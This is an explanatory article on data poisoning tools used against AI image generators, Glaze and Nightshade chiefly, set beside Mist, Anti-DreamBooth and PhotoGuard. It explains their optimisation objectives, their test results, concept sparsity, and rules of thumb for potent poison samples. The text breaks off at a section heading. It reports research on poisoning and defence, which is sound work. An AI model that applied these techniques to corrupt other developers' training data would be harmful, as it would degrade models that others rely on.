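# Data poisoning tools against AI image generators, and whether language models are vulnerable too

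## How image generators learn from scraped pictures, and what poisoning means

Data poisoning tools for images slightly change a picture's pixels so that an AI image generator trained on the picture learns the wrong thing from it. The SAND Lab, a computer security group at the University of Chicago, gives away the two best-known tools, Glaze and Nightshade, for free. Glaze adds a *cloak* to an artist's works, a small computed change meant to keep other people from teaching a generator that artist's style. Nightshade targets the large general models that companies train and millions of people use. For example, a model trained on enough Nightshade images draws a cow when a user asks for a car. Artists use these tools because developers collected their work from the web without asking. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also gather much of their training material from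 the web, and security researchers have studied the same kind of attack on those models.

### From captioned pictures to a generator

A text-to-image generator learns from images paired with text that describes them. On the web that text is usually the ALT text, a description that a page's author stores with the image for screen readers to speak aloud and for browsers to display if the image fails to load. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the tool, puts the training sets of generators like Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 at between 500 million and 5 billion scraped images. (Stability AI and academic partners released Stable Diffusion, an open generator, in 2022, the same year OpenAI released DALL-E 2.) No one looks through a collection of that size. An automated model typically removes only the pairs whose caption says too little or fits the image badly.

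Training on raw pixels is slow because a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values for each, is a list of 786,432 numbers. Generators of the Stable Diffusion type, known as latent diffusion models, therefore first compress the picture with a neural network called an *encoder*. The encoder in the first versions of Stable Diffusion reduces it to 16,384 numbers. These numbers give the picture's position in *feature space*, where pictures with similar content lie close together. The rest of the generator learns only from this compressed version, and a matching decoder turns points in feature space back into pixels. Distance in feature space only roughly matches visual similarity, so someone with a copy of the encoder can compute two pictures that look the same to a person but lie far apart in that space. Glaze and Nightshade both exploit this mismatch.

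The part that learns to draw is a second network, the *denoiser*. In each training step the program takes the compressed picture z, mixes random noise ε into it, and gives the denoiser the noisy result z_t, the noise level t and the caption c. The denoiser has to estimate the noise. Its error is

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε_θ is the estimate and θ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The program shifts the weights a little to shrink the error and moves on to the next pair. Captions help with the task, because noise is easier to separate from a dog when the word "dog" comes with the picture, and over very many steps the weights come to tie the word to the shapes and textures that accompany it. To make a new image the generator starts from pure noise, removes some of it at a time under the guidance of the user's prompt, and decodes what is left.

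Training does not check whether captions are accurate. If enough of the pictures captioned "dog" show cats, the model lowers its error by drawing a cat for that caption.

Developers and researchers use CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, at several stages of this process. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million pairs so that an image and its own caption land near each other in a shared space, while mismatched ones land far apart. The cosine of the angle between the two points is a score for how well a text fits a picture. Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 use CLIP's text encoder to turn prompts into numbers. LAION, the German non-profit whose collections supplied Stable Diffusion's training data, used the score to filter them, dropping English pairs below 0.28. Researchers also use CLIP to judge whether a generator's output matches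 the prompt. Shan and colleagues measured the success of their attacks that way and also had people inspect the outputs, a sensible precaution because CLIP makes mistakes.

### Who trains, and on what

Training *from scratch* starts with random weights and a full web-scale dataset, and it takes the resources of a company or well-funded laboratory. Shan and colleagues cite figures of about 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or some $600,000, for the first version of Stable Diffusion. Training from scratch produces a *base model*, the general model that all its users share.

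Because of that cost, developers commonly take an existing base model and train it further on newly collected data, which is called *continuous training*. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were each developed from an earlier version, and SDXL 1.0, a larger model from 2023, was developed from SDXL 0.9. Companies such as NovelAI, Scenario.gg and Lensa AI continuously train public models on pictures chosen for their own products, and some online platforms sell continuous training as a service. This gives poisoners regular opportunities, because developers keep adding newly scraped pictures. But the poison has to overwrite what the model has already learned, such as how to draw a dog, and a developer who notices the damage can go back to the old weights. Poisoning tools also cannot affect pictures that were scraped before 2023, because the tools did not exist yet.

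*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Someone at home can fine-tune a local copy of Stable Diffusion on 10 to 20 works by a single artist so that it produces new images in that artist's style. This is called *style mimicry*, and Glaze is meant to stop it. Fine-tuning a local copy doesn't change the original model that other people use.

These situations differ in how much of the training data a poisoner can alter. An artist who cloaks everything she posts may control nearly all of the 20 pictures a mimic uses, but perhaps only a few hundred of the hundreds of millions used to train a base model. Glaze is designed on the assumption that most or all of the training images are cloaked. Nightshade is designed to poison a base model with a small number of very potent samples, whether the developer trains the model from scratch or updates it. The two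 tools are not simply interchangeable. When Shan and colleagues adapted Glaze to poison a base model, it performed poorly. A test of style cloaks on a home user's fine-tuned copy is therefore weak evidence about what happens to a company's base model, and vice versa.

### What counts as data poisoning

Data poisoning means putting material into a model's training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly. The poisoner need never touch the model. Shan and colleagues set out what their attacker can do: add a small number of image and caption pairs to the training data, and experiment on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. The attacker has no access to the developer's training run or to the finished product. Posting pictures where a scraper will find them is enough, which puts the attack within the means of an ordinary internet user. ("Attack" and "attacker" are the standard words in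 computer security and imply no blame. Here the attacker may well be an illustrator defending her own drawings.)

An *adversarial example* is an input that fools a trained model. A well-known one comes from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it a gibbon after the researchers add a faint computed pattern to the pixels. The model's weights θ stay fixed, and the attacker looks for a small change δ to an input x that makes the output f_θ(x + δ) wrong. In poisoning, the attacker chooses some of the training data, so the poison affects θ itself. The damage then extends to unaltered inputs, such as a plain request for a picture of a dog. Poisoning is also harder to plan, because the attacker has to predict the effect of a training run that someone else will carry out later, on data the attacker has mostly never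 seen.

Data poisoning is easily confused with adversarial examples because Glaze and Nightshade compute their pixel changes in much the same way as one computes an adversarial example. They search for a small change, δ, that moves the picture elsewhere in the feature space of an already trained encoder. They count as poisoning tools because the altered pictures are meant to be used as training data.

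A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern of pixels or an odd phrase. Poisoning the training data is one way to create a backdoor, but someone with direct access to the training process can also create one. The earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models that Shan and colleagues review assumed such access, either to the denoising steps or to the error that training minimises. Nightshade needs no trigger and spoils the response to everyday prompts for every user.

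A *watermark* marks a picture so that a person or a detector can tell where it came from. It isn't meant to change what a model learns, but visible watermarks sometimes do. Getty Images' 2023 complaint against Stability AI included generated pictures with a garbled Getty watermark, which the model had learned from its training images like any other recurring shape. This was a side effect of scraping. Getty had not added the watermark to change what models learn, so it would be a stretch to call it poisoning.

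A mislabeled image can be noise or poison, depending on the purpose and quantity of the uploads. Suppose a photo of a cat has the ALT text "a dog running in snow". It is not an adversarial example, because its pixels are unaltered and a finished model will process it like any other cat photo. If a careless shop owner wrote the caption, the pair is ordinary noise, which is common on the web. If someone uploads hundreds of such pairs to make generators draw cats for "dog", they are *dirty-label* poison, the crudest kind, in which the caption plainly does not match the image. The file can be identical in both cases, so a developer's filter can't tell them apart when it scores one pair at a time.

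A cloaked painting has a true caption and looks nearly the same as the original to a person. It can poison a model only if someone adds it to a training set. If that person manages to remove the cloak first, the artist gains nothing.

The last case is a photo protected by PhotoGuard, a tool that Hadi Salman and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2023. PhotoGuard is often listed with Glaze and Nightshade because it also makes faint changes to pixels, but it is designed to disrupt AI editing. For example, someone might give a trained generator a photo of a real person and ask for the same person in a different setting. PhotoGuard's changes mislead the encoder, or the whole denoising process, so the edit looks unrealistic. No training takes place and no weights change, so the protected photo is an adversarial example. Whether PhotoGuard works is therefore a separate question from whether anyone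 can poison a generator.

### Glaze, Nightshade and the generators of their day

Ben Zhao, a professor of computer science, leads the University of Chicago team with Heather Zheng. Shawn Shan, then a doctoral student there, is the first author of the papers on both tools. The Glaze paper came out in February 2023 and the software in March. Glaze was made for artists who objected that strangers were fine-tuning generators on their portfolios and publishing imitations, and that the companies behind the base models had already taken the same pictures for training. Its home page displays protected works by Karla Ortiz and Sarah Andersen, who were among those who sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in January 2023 over the use of their pictures for training.

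Nightshade, which the team described in October 2023 and released in January 2024, addresses that second complaint. Artists could already join opt-out lists or add a line to their websites asking crawlers to stay away. Shan and colleagues object that model trainers can easily ignore these requests, and that nobody can enforce them or verify that a developer has honoured them. They propose Nightshade as a deterrent, because developers who scrape the images anyway risk damaging their models. They intend it for film studios, game producers and book publishers as well as individual artists.

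Zhao told VentureBeat in late January 2024 that people had downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and Glaze 2.2 million times since its release in 2023. These are the team's own counts, and they don't show how many poisoned pictures ended up in training sets, because one person may download several versions and another may never process an image. The team still maintains Glaze, which is now at version 2.2. The University of Chicago says the previous version, 2.1, included changes to resist a new attack on the cloaks.

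The commercial generators have changed much more than the tools have. The table lists the main image models that the two best-known companies offered at each date.

| Date | OpenAI | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (Glaze software) | DALL-E 2 | V4 as default, V5 just out |
| October 2023 (Nightshade paper) | DALL-E 3, newly in ChatGPT | V5.2 |
| January 2024 (Nightshade software) | DALL-E 3 | V5.2 as default, V6 on offer |
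| November 2026 | GPT-Image-2.6, in two variants | V8.2, with Niji 8 for anime |

DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, but unlike Stable Diffusion, it first turned the prompt into a CLIP representation of an image and then generated a picture to match. Midjourney, from a small independent company of the same name, ran mainly through the chat service Discord, and the company did not publish its design. Its images were already good. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *Midjourney 5.1* (2023) that when he asked V5 for pelicans having a tea party, he got four photorealistic groups of pelicans, though none of the birds was holding its tea.

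OpenAI has since retired both the DALL-E models and the name. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* told developers that DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 would shut down on 12 May 2026, and Notebookcheck reported that the last remnant would leave ChatGPT on 30 August. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) is dated 8 September, and version 2.6 followed on 4 November. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026), the company said at that release that its users were making about 4 billion images a week. Business Today's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here* describes the two models that developers get in version 2.6, Flare for fast general work and Sunburst for higher quality and more consistent edits. OpenAI has already scheduled GPT-Image-2, released in April 2026, to shut down in February 2027.

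Midjourney released new versions more slowly at first. Its *Version* page dates V7 to April 2025 and V8.1 to 30 April 2026, and the company later announced V8.1 as its new default. Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, lists a V8.2 editing model in August and a standard V8.2 model alongside it by October. On 24 November, niji・journey's *Welcome to Niji 8!* (2026) announced the eighth version of the anime series, which Midjourney develops with a partner company.

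According to The Decoder's *Midjourney V8 rolls out with 5x faster generation*, Midjourney's V8 still relies purely on diffusion, whereas newer models from OpenAI and Google also use autoregressive parts. These build up an image piece by piece, much as a language model adds one word after another. Shan and colleagues ran their poisoning experiments on diffusion models, so their results apply more readily to Midjourney's design than to OpenAI's. The sources of training data have changed less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* still lists publicly available information on the internet among them, so a picture that an artist posts today can in principle end up in the training data.

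## How Glaze and similar style cloaks mislead a fine-tuned model

A style cloak is meant to make a generator learn a style other than the artist's when a forger fine-tunes it on the cloaked works. The generator still draws castles and dragons on request, but in a style that nobody would mistake for the artist's.

Forgers fine-tune models because typing an artist's name into a prompt works only for well-known artists. Stable Diffusion's training data included many pictures by the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski with his name in the captions, so "a painting in the style of Greg Rutkowski" produces a fair imitation. This doesn't work for most working illustrators. In the first case to attract wide notice, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and released it for free. The University of Chicago team behind Glaze found that this kind of fine-tuning takes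 about 18 minutes on an old home graphics card.

In the team's *threat model*, the list of what each side can do, the artist has a laptop and a copy of a public encoder such as Stable Diffusion's, and she cloaks each picture before posting it. The forger, who may be a hobbyist or a company, has a good open model, plenty of computing power, the artist's posted works and full knowledge of Glaze. Two assumptions favour the artist: the forger's training set is small and mostly or entirely cloaked, and the forger's encoder is the same as hers or similar to it. The encoder assumption is fair for home users, most of whom start from Stable Diffusion. The training-set assumption is much more realistic for a newcomer than for an artist with ten years of uncloaked drawings on a portfolio site.

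### Why cloaks for faces were not enough

Cloaks for photographs of faces came before style cloaks. Fawkes, from the laboratory that later made Glaze, shifts a portrait in the feature space of a face-recognition model so that the model learns the wrong face. When the team adapted Fawkes to artworks, using the same encoder and perturbation budget as Glaze, only 41% of the artists who judged the result called the protection successful. Adapted versions of PhotoGuard and LowKey, another face cloak, did worse.

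The team's explanation is that a face recogniser keeps mainly what distinguishes one person from another, while a generator's encoder has to keep enough for the decoder to rebuild the whole picture, including objects, positions, colours and style. Moving a picture a given distance in the generator's feature space therefore takes larger pixel changes. A cloak that alters everything at once also wastes most of its allowed change on details such as the outline of a mountain, which the artist has no reason to hide.

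A good cloak should change the features that carry style and leave the others alone, but nobody has a formula for style. Impressionism probably has more to do with colour and cubism more with shape, and one painter's style may look different from picture to picture. Glaze avoids this problem with *style transfer*, an existing technique that repaints a picture in another style while keeping its subject and layout. Comparing the original with the repainted version isolates the style without anyone having to define it.

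### One painting, step by step

Suppose an illustrator has painted a mountain lake in smooth, realistic detail and wants to post it.

Glaze first chooses a target style, T. It runs a few pictures by each artist in a public collection through the encoder and averages the results to get a centre for each style. It does the same for the illustrator's works, ranks the candidates by how far their centres are from hers, and picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The team's experiments used 1,119 candidates, so about 280 would qualify. A target too close to her style would be useless because a forger's customers might never notice the switch. Fauvism and Impressionism, for instance, look alike to an untrained eye. Glaze also leaves out the farthest quarter, presumably because a very distant style would need a bigger change than the budget allows. Suppose it picks Van Gogh. The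 illustrator does best to keep this target for all her works, so that the cloaked pictures all shift the forger's model in the same direction.

Next, Glaze makes the style-transferred version, Ω(x, T), where x is the original painting. Stable Diffusion can produce it from the painting and a prompt such as "an oil painting by Van Gogh", returning the same lake under the same peaks in thick swirling strokes. The illustrator never posts this picture, which Glaze uses only as a target.

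The last step computes the cloak, δ, by looking for the pixel change that minimises

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − p, 0)

Here x + δ is the file the illustrator posts, and Φ is the encoder. The first term is the squared distance in feature space between that file and the Van Gogh version. Because both pictures show the same lake, most of the distance between them comes from style, so reducing it uses the budget mostly to change style.

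The second term keeps the cloak faint. LPIPS measures how different two images look to a person, with 0 for identical images, and p is the perturbation budget, 0.05 in most of the team's tests. The term is zero as long as the LPIPS score stays under p. Any visible change beyond p adds to the total at a rate set by α. Earlier cloaking tools often limited how far any single pixel could move. LPIPS follows human perception more closely, so the program can make larger changes where people are less likely to see them.

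The program calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total, adjusts all the pixels a little to lower the total, and repeats this 500 times. This takes a little over a minute on a fast graphics card and about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. A person still sees a smooth, realistic lake, perhaps with a faint texture.

A forger downloads two dozen of her cloaked pictures, runs them through a captioning program, and adds her name to the end of every caption. In the team's tests, the program described cloaked pictures correctly, probably because the cloak barely affects their content. During fine-tuning, the denoiser receives only the encoder's output for each picture, which for this painting lies some way towards Van Gogh's lake. The denoiser learns to associate the illustrator's name with thick strokes because doing so lowers its error. When the forger later asks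 for a castle in her style, the model produces one with thick strokes.

A style cloak can work without fully reaching its target style, because a generator's output varies continuously and a partial shift produces a blend of two styles. Van Gogh's brushwork in a realistic portrait, for example, ruins it for anyone who wanted a convincing imitation. A face recogniser, by contrast, returns one name or another, so a cloak that goes only halfway may change nothing.

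### Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) sorts style protections by the part of the generator they attack. Glaze attacks the encoder, Anti-DreamBooth attacks the denoiser, and Mist has a mode for each.

*Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) aims every artwork at the same target image, y, instead of repainting each one. In the encoder mode, which the paper calls textural, the program minimises ‖E(y) − E(x + δ)‖, where E is the encoder, x is the artwork and δ is the cloak. The usual target is a dense pattern of the word "MIST", and the cloak resembles a faint watermark behind the picture. The method does not try to single out style. It also measures visibility more crudely, by forbidding any colour value to move more than 17 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. When the target was a plain black image,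 the cloak almost disappeared after the researchers cropped and resized the pictures, but patterned targets held up better.

The denoiser mode, which Liang and Wu call semantic, looks for the pixel change that maximizes the denoiser's training error, without using a target. This makes the picture seem unlike anything the model has learned. Mist's default mode combines the two objectives.

Liang and Wu compared the modes on Van Gogh's paintings against two ways of teaching a generator a new style. *DreamBooth* fine-tunes the denoiser's weights. *Textual inversion* leaves the weights unchanged and learns only a new vocabulary entry that stands for the style. The table gives the precision of the resulting images, roughly the share that resemble the source paintings, so a low number means good protection.

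| Cloak | Textual inversion | Same, after crop and resize | DreamBooth | Same, after crop and resize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Encoder mode | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Denoiser mode | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Both (default) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

Attacks on the denoiser work best when the denoiser stays unchanged. DreamBooth changes it, which weakens the attack, and after cropping the attack has no effect. The encoder is a more reliable target because common fine-tuning methods leave it unchanged. Retraining it would alter the feature space that the rest of the generator depends on. The test was small, with one painter, 50 images per model and no human judges, and Liang and Wu found no consistent pattern when they varied the mix of the two objectives.

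*Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) finds that a cloak works mainly through its effect on the encoder, even when the program computes the cloak to raise the denoiser's error. This is plausible because a change to the pixels can reach the denoiser only through the encoder.

*Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) aims to protect people's faces from a forger who collects a few photos of someone, fine-tunes an image generator on them with DreamBooth, and makes fake pictures of that person. The cloak should make the denoiser's error on the person's photos as large as possible. But fine-tuning on the cloaked photos changes the denoiser's weights, so a cloak that fools Stable Diffusion's denoiser before fine-tuning may not fool it afterward.

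Le and colleagues deal with this by simulating the forger's fine-tuning as they compute the cloaks. Their program keeps a working copy of the generator. In each round, it clones that copy and fine-tunes the clone on uncloaked photos of the person. It then adjusts the cloaks to raise the clone's error and fine-tunes the working copy on the newly cloaked photos. The next round starts from the updated working copy, so the program computes later cloaks against a model that has already learned from cloaked photos.

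Le and colleagues tested this on 50 people from a public collection of photos, using four photos of each. After fine-tuning on ordinary photos, a face detector found no face in 7% of the generated images. With cloaked photos, the figure was 63%. The effect was weaker on a second collection, where failures rose from 10% to 31%. In a separate trial, 40 people looked at sets of six generated images and counted the good ones. The average fell from 4.72 with ordinary photos to 0.42 with cloaked ones. Le and colleagues also tried steering the denoiser towards a chosen target image, which is closer to Glaze's approach, but in the main test the detector failed only 7% of the time, the same as with no cloak.

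Anti-DreamBooth's cloaks are probably easier to see than Glaze's. At the default strength they scored 0.21 on LPIPS, about four times Glaze's usual limit, although the two teams may have computed the score differently. Hönig and colleagues found that Anti-DreamBooth also hinders style mimicry, though it wasn't designed to.

### The Glaze team's own tests

Nobody can define a style exactly, so the University of Chicago team asked artists whether the imitations had failed. It surveyed 1,156 artists, recruited through professional networks such as the Concept Art Association and the Animation Guild, and surveyed 151 in more detail in a follow-up. Each artist saw four imitations next to four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale from "not successful at all" to "very successful". The success rate is the share of ratings in the top two grades.

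The team fine-tuned its own models to produce the imitations. Four working artists each supplied 26 to 34 private pictures that were not in the public training sets. The team also used 30 pictures by each of 195 historical artists, such as Monet and Van Gogh, and people rated imitations of nine of these artists. The historical artists are a harder test because the base model has already learned their styles.

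The team also used CLIP to test the protection automatically. CLIP picked the three most likely genres for each imitation from a list of 40, and the team counted the protection as successful if the artist's real genre was not among them. This test detects only large changes of style and does not measure picture quality.

The generators were Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL-E-mega, an open model that follows the design of OpenAI's first DALL-E. The team also uploaded pictures to Scenario.gg, a commercial fine-tuning service, without knowing which model or method the service used.

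| Generator | Artists imitated | Rated successful without Glaze | Rated successful with Glaze | Genre changed with Glaze (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Working | 4.6% | 94.3% | 96.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Historical | 4.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| DALL-E-mega | Working | 31.9% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| DALL-E-mega | Historical | 29.8% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| Scenario.gg | Working | 6.2% | 92.5% | 94.2% |
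| Scenario.gg | Historical | 7.2% | 92.1% | 93.9% |

The column without Glaze shows how often raters thought an imitation had failed even though no cloak was used. DALL-E-mega's figures there are high because it is a weak generator that often imitated badly on its own.

The raters were hardly neutral, since over 88% of the artists surveyed wanted to use Glaze on their own work and they were asked how well a protection had succeeded. But the same group rated the uncloaked imitations, and hardly anyone called those failed imitations, so goodwill towards the tool can't explain a gap of nearly 90 points. A more serious limitation is that the Glaze team chose the fine-tuning procedure. Hönig and colleagues later used a different off-the-shelf script and found Glaze much weaker, even before they tried to remove the cloaks.

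The artist's encoder doesn't have to match the forger's exactly. When the team computed the cloaks with one encoder and fine-tuned a generator that used another, with a different design and training data, the cloaks' success rate stayed above 90%. Generating many images didn't help the forger much either. The team generated 100 images from a single prompt and used CLIP to check whether any were in the right genre. At least one was in 4.3% of cases, and most of the artists who saw these images still judged them failed imitations.

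The team then tried several countermeasures on behalf of the forger:

- Adding random noise to the cloaked pictures, or compressing them heavily as JPEG files, before fine-tuning left the success rate above 87%.
- Cleaning up or enlarging the generated images afterwards brought it down to about 85%.
- Retraining the encoder to give the cloaked and uncloaked versions of a picture the same features left it above 88%. The retraining weakened the cloak's influence on the style, but it also spoiled the generator's images.
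- A detector that had 20 known originals to compare with found barely half of the cloaked works, and more than a third of the pictures it flagged were innocent.

Some of this success has little to do with the cloak, because artists counted an ugly imitation as a successful protection, and noise and compression make imitations ugly. The tests therefore show that these methods didn't give the forger a usable result, but not that the cloak survived. Hönig and colleagues got good imitations by combining similar tools more carefully, and the Glaze team responded by releasing version 2.1.

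### Partly cloaked portfolios

Most established artists already have uncloaked work online, and the team acknowledges that a forger could copy their style from this work alone. When a forger trains a model on both cloaked and uncloaked pictures, the imitations get closer to the real style as the uncloaked share rises, but the reported loss of protection is small. With only a quarter of the pictures cloaked, the cloak's success rate was still 87.2%.

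Le and colleagues found a much steeper decline for faces. When all four photos were cloaked, the face detector found no face in 63% of the generated images. With one uncloaked photo, this fell to 50%, and with two, to 29%. When only one photo was cloaked, also a quarter of the set, the rate was 8%, about the same as with no protection. The experiments used different tools and very different measures, so both results can be right. An artist who compares styles by eye will object to a slight oddity long before a face detector stops finding a face. But an artist who has cloaked only her recent work should probably not count on 87%.

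How fast an artist can shift the balance from uncloaked to cloaked work depends on how much she produces. Among surveyed artists who already had work online, over 40% expected to increase the number of pictures they had posted by more than 25% in the coming year. If they cloaked every new picture, at least a fifth of their pictures online would be cloaked by the end of that year. Over 81% said their style had changed during their career, and half of those worried less about theft of their old style.

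### How much visible change artists accept

Artists use the pictures they post as advertising, so a cloak that spoils them defeats its purpose. Over 95% of the surveyed artists post work online. Of these, 53% had already cut back on what they post or expected to because of AI imitation, and many of them thought posting less would hurt their careers. To find out whether cloaking was an acceptable alternative, the researchers showed each artist three pairs of original and cloaked pictures and asked whether they would put the cloaked one on their own website.

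At the usual budget of 0.05, more than 92% of the artists were willing or very willing to post the cloaked picture. A fainter cloak, at 0.03, raised this only to 94.3%. The team was surprised that almost a third would still post the picture at 0.2, where anyone can see the cloak. Some explained that losing their style to an imitator would be far worse than a slightly damaged image, and over 80% already used watermarks or low-resolution copies to discourage theft.

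Stronger cloaks brought little extra protection in the team's tests. The success rate on Stable Diffusion rose from 93.3% at a budget of 0.05 to 95.9% at 0.1 and 96.1% at 0.2, so the team had good reason to keep the faint setting. These results, however, are for the first version of Glaze. Hönig and colleagues compared later versions at their highest setting on one cartoonist's work and found that version 2.0 left more visible marks than version 1.1.1.

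### Why a cloak hardly harms a base model

A few hundred cloaked pictures would have little effect on a new base model, but each picture has much more influence in fine-tuning because it is repeated so often. Fine-tuning in the Glaze experiments ran for 3,000 steps with 32 pictures per step, so each picture in a set of 24 was used about 4,000 times. If the artist was little known, the generator had also learned almost nothing about the style beforehand that could counteract the cloaked pictures.

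A single picture has much less influence on the training of a base model than on fine-tuning, and clean pictures compete with the altered ones throughout training. In their work on Nightshade, Shan and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch on a million captioned images and attacked 121 concepts. On average, 2,260 clean images were related to each concept. The large existing models they also attacked had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 images.

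Cloaks from different artists also don't add up to one large attack. The encoder still represents a cloaked picture of a lake as a lake, and the caption still fits, so the picture doesn't distort what the model learns about lakes. It can mislead the model only about style, mainly the style associated with one artist's name. Glaze picks the target style at random, so different artists' cloaks usually shift the model toward different styles.

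Someone might still deliberately use the method against a common concept. When Shan and colleagues adapted Glaze for this, a successful attack took about 800 altered pictures, roughly as many as plain mislabelling needed.

The numbers are so close because Glaze moves the features of one picture towards those of another. If the optimisation succeeded completely, the encoder would produce the same features for both files, and training on the cloaked picture would have exactly the same effect as training on the other picture with the wrong caption. The cloak hides the mismatch from a person looking at the file, but the generator learns no more from the cloaked picture than from an openly mislabelled one. An attacker who wants to corrupt a base model with fewer samples has to find pictures and captions that each do more damage, which is the problem Nightshade was designed to address.

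## How Nightshade makes a model learn the wrong concept

The main reason to doubt that anyone could poison a base model is the size of its training set. Researchers first studied poisoning on classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories, and attackers typically needed at least one poisoned sample for every five clean ones. At that ratio, a training set of 600 million pictures would take at least 120 million poisoned ones. Shan (2025) writes in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* that people commonly concluded the attack wasn't feasible against a generator trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, because it would need millions of poisoned ones.

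There was already some evidence that this ratio doesn't carry over to very large datasets. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an experiment on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. The researchers replaced 1,000 of the images, or 0.00025%, in their own copy and trained a CLIP model on the result. In 60% of attempts, the attack made the model put a single chosen picture in the wrong category. That goal is much narrower than Nightshade's, which is to change what a generator draws for every prompt that mentions a dog.

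Shan and colleagues argue that the amount of poison should be compared with the number of training pictures related to the targeted concept, not with the size of the whole training set. Those pictures are only a tiny share of the set, and the poison competes only with them. Ordinary pictures of the concept also differ so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, while an attacker can make all the poisoned ones push the model in the same direction.

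### How few pictures show a dragon

Shan and colleagues call the scarcity of data on each concept *concept sparsity*. They measured it on LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images that LAION selected for their looks and developers often use to train generators. They treated every noun in the captions as a concept and counted how many captions contained it. Over 92% of the concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000. "Dragon", a popular word in prompts, appeared in 0.049%, or about 294,000.

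A generator also learns something about dragons from captions that use related words, so the team added the pairs for words whose representations in CLIP's text encoder lie close to "dragon". This raised the share to 0.104%, or about 624,000 images.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found the same lopsided pattern with a more careful count. They took 4,029 concepts from standard tests of image models and looked for them in five datasets, including LAION-Aesthetic. They searched the captions for each concept and used an image tagger to check whether the picture showed it. In every dataset, a large fraction of the concepts were rare. Captions often didn't match their pictures (a photo captioned "our weekend at the lake", for instance, may well show a dog), so searching captions alone gives only a rough count of the pictures that show a concept.

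The concept frequencies were strongly correlated across datasets, even though different groups had collected and cleaned the data in different ways. A company's unpublished web dataset therefore probably has few examples of many of the same concepts, and an attacker who can't see it can make a fair guess at which ones from a public dataset. Udandarao and colleagues also found that models need exponentially more examples of a concept for each equal improvement in performance, and that they don't learn rare concepts properly. An attacker who targets a rare concept presumably has less of the model's earlier learning to overwrite.

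Poison competes mainly with its own concept's data because of how the denoiser uses captions. A photo captioned "a kettle" mostly affects the weights that respond to "kettle" and does little to what the model draws for "dragon". The hundreds of millions of pictures unrelated to dragons therefore offer "dragon" hardly any protection against poison. The separation between concepts is imperfect because they all share one set of weights. Pictures of puppies help a model draw dogs, and poison aimed at "dog" also damages "puppy", an effect that Shan and colleagues call bleed-through.

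Sparsity is only part of the answer to the objection. One poisoned picture for every five of the 624,000 dragon-related images would be about 125,000 pictures. That is about a thousand times fewer than 120 million, but still far more than most attackers could produce, and Shan reports that 50 Nightshade images will probably make one version of Stable Diffusion draw cows when asked for a "car". Continuous training helps the attacker somewhat, because the poison competes directly only with newly collected pictures. To close most of the remaining gap, each poisoned picture has to affect the model more than a clean one does.

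### Why consistent pictures count for more

For each training example, the program computes a *gradient*, which determines how far and in which direction the example moves the model's weights. Movements in the same direction add up, and opposite ones cancel out.

Web pictures with "dog" in the caption vary widely. They include a greyhound on a beach, a cartoon bulldog, a sack of dog food, and a woman whose dog is barely visible behind her. The captions vary just as much, and most mention other things too, so the gradients from these image-caption pairs point in many directions.

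Suppose every picture moves the model's weights by one unit. If 10,000 clean pictures move them in unrelated directions, the total movement is only about 100 units, the square root of 10,000. An attacker can match that with 100 pictures that all push the same way. But real dog pictures must have something in common, or no model would learn to draw a dog. If a tenth of each clean picture's push went in a shared "dog" direction, the 10,000 pictures would add up to 1,000 units, and the attacker would need 1,000 pictures instead of 100. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on how much ordinary pictures of a concept have in common.

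*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) offers some independent evidence that LAION pictures of the same concept have less in common than one might expect. ImageNet is an older collection of photos in 1,000 categories that researchers have long used to train classifiers. The paper builds a counterpart from LAION pictures whose captions match ImageNet's categories. In one version, with 831,000 pictures in 938 categories, the pictures within a category were significantly less alike than ImageNet's in more than 70% of the categories. This fits the premise of inconsistent data, but the paper compares pictures, not the gradients they produce in a generator.

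How much each image changes the model's weights also matters. A model that already draws dogs well makes little avoidable error on another ordinary dog photo, so the photo barely changes the weights. A cat photo captioned "dog" causes a larger error and therefore a larger correction. In principle, an attacker would choose image-caption pairs with large gradients that all point away from those of the clean data, but she can't compute these gradients without the developer's model and training data.

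Shan and colleagues replace this calculation with two rules of thumb. The caption should name the concept under attack clearly and mention little else, so that the poison mostly affects the weights tied to that word. The image should show one unrelated concept, the *destination*, just as clearly, so that every sample moves the weights towards the same wrong concept.

### Cats with dog captions

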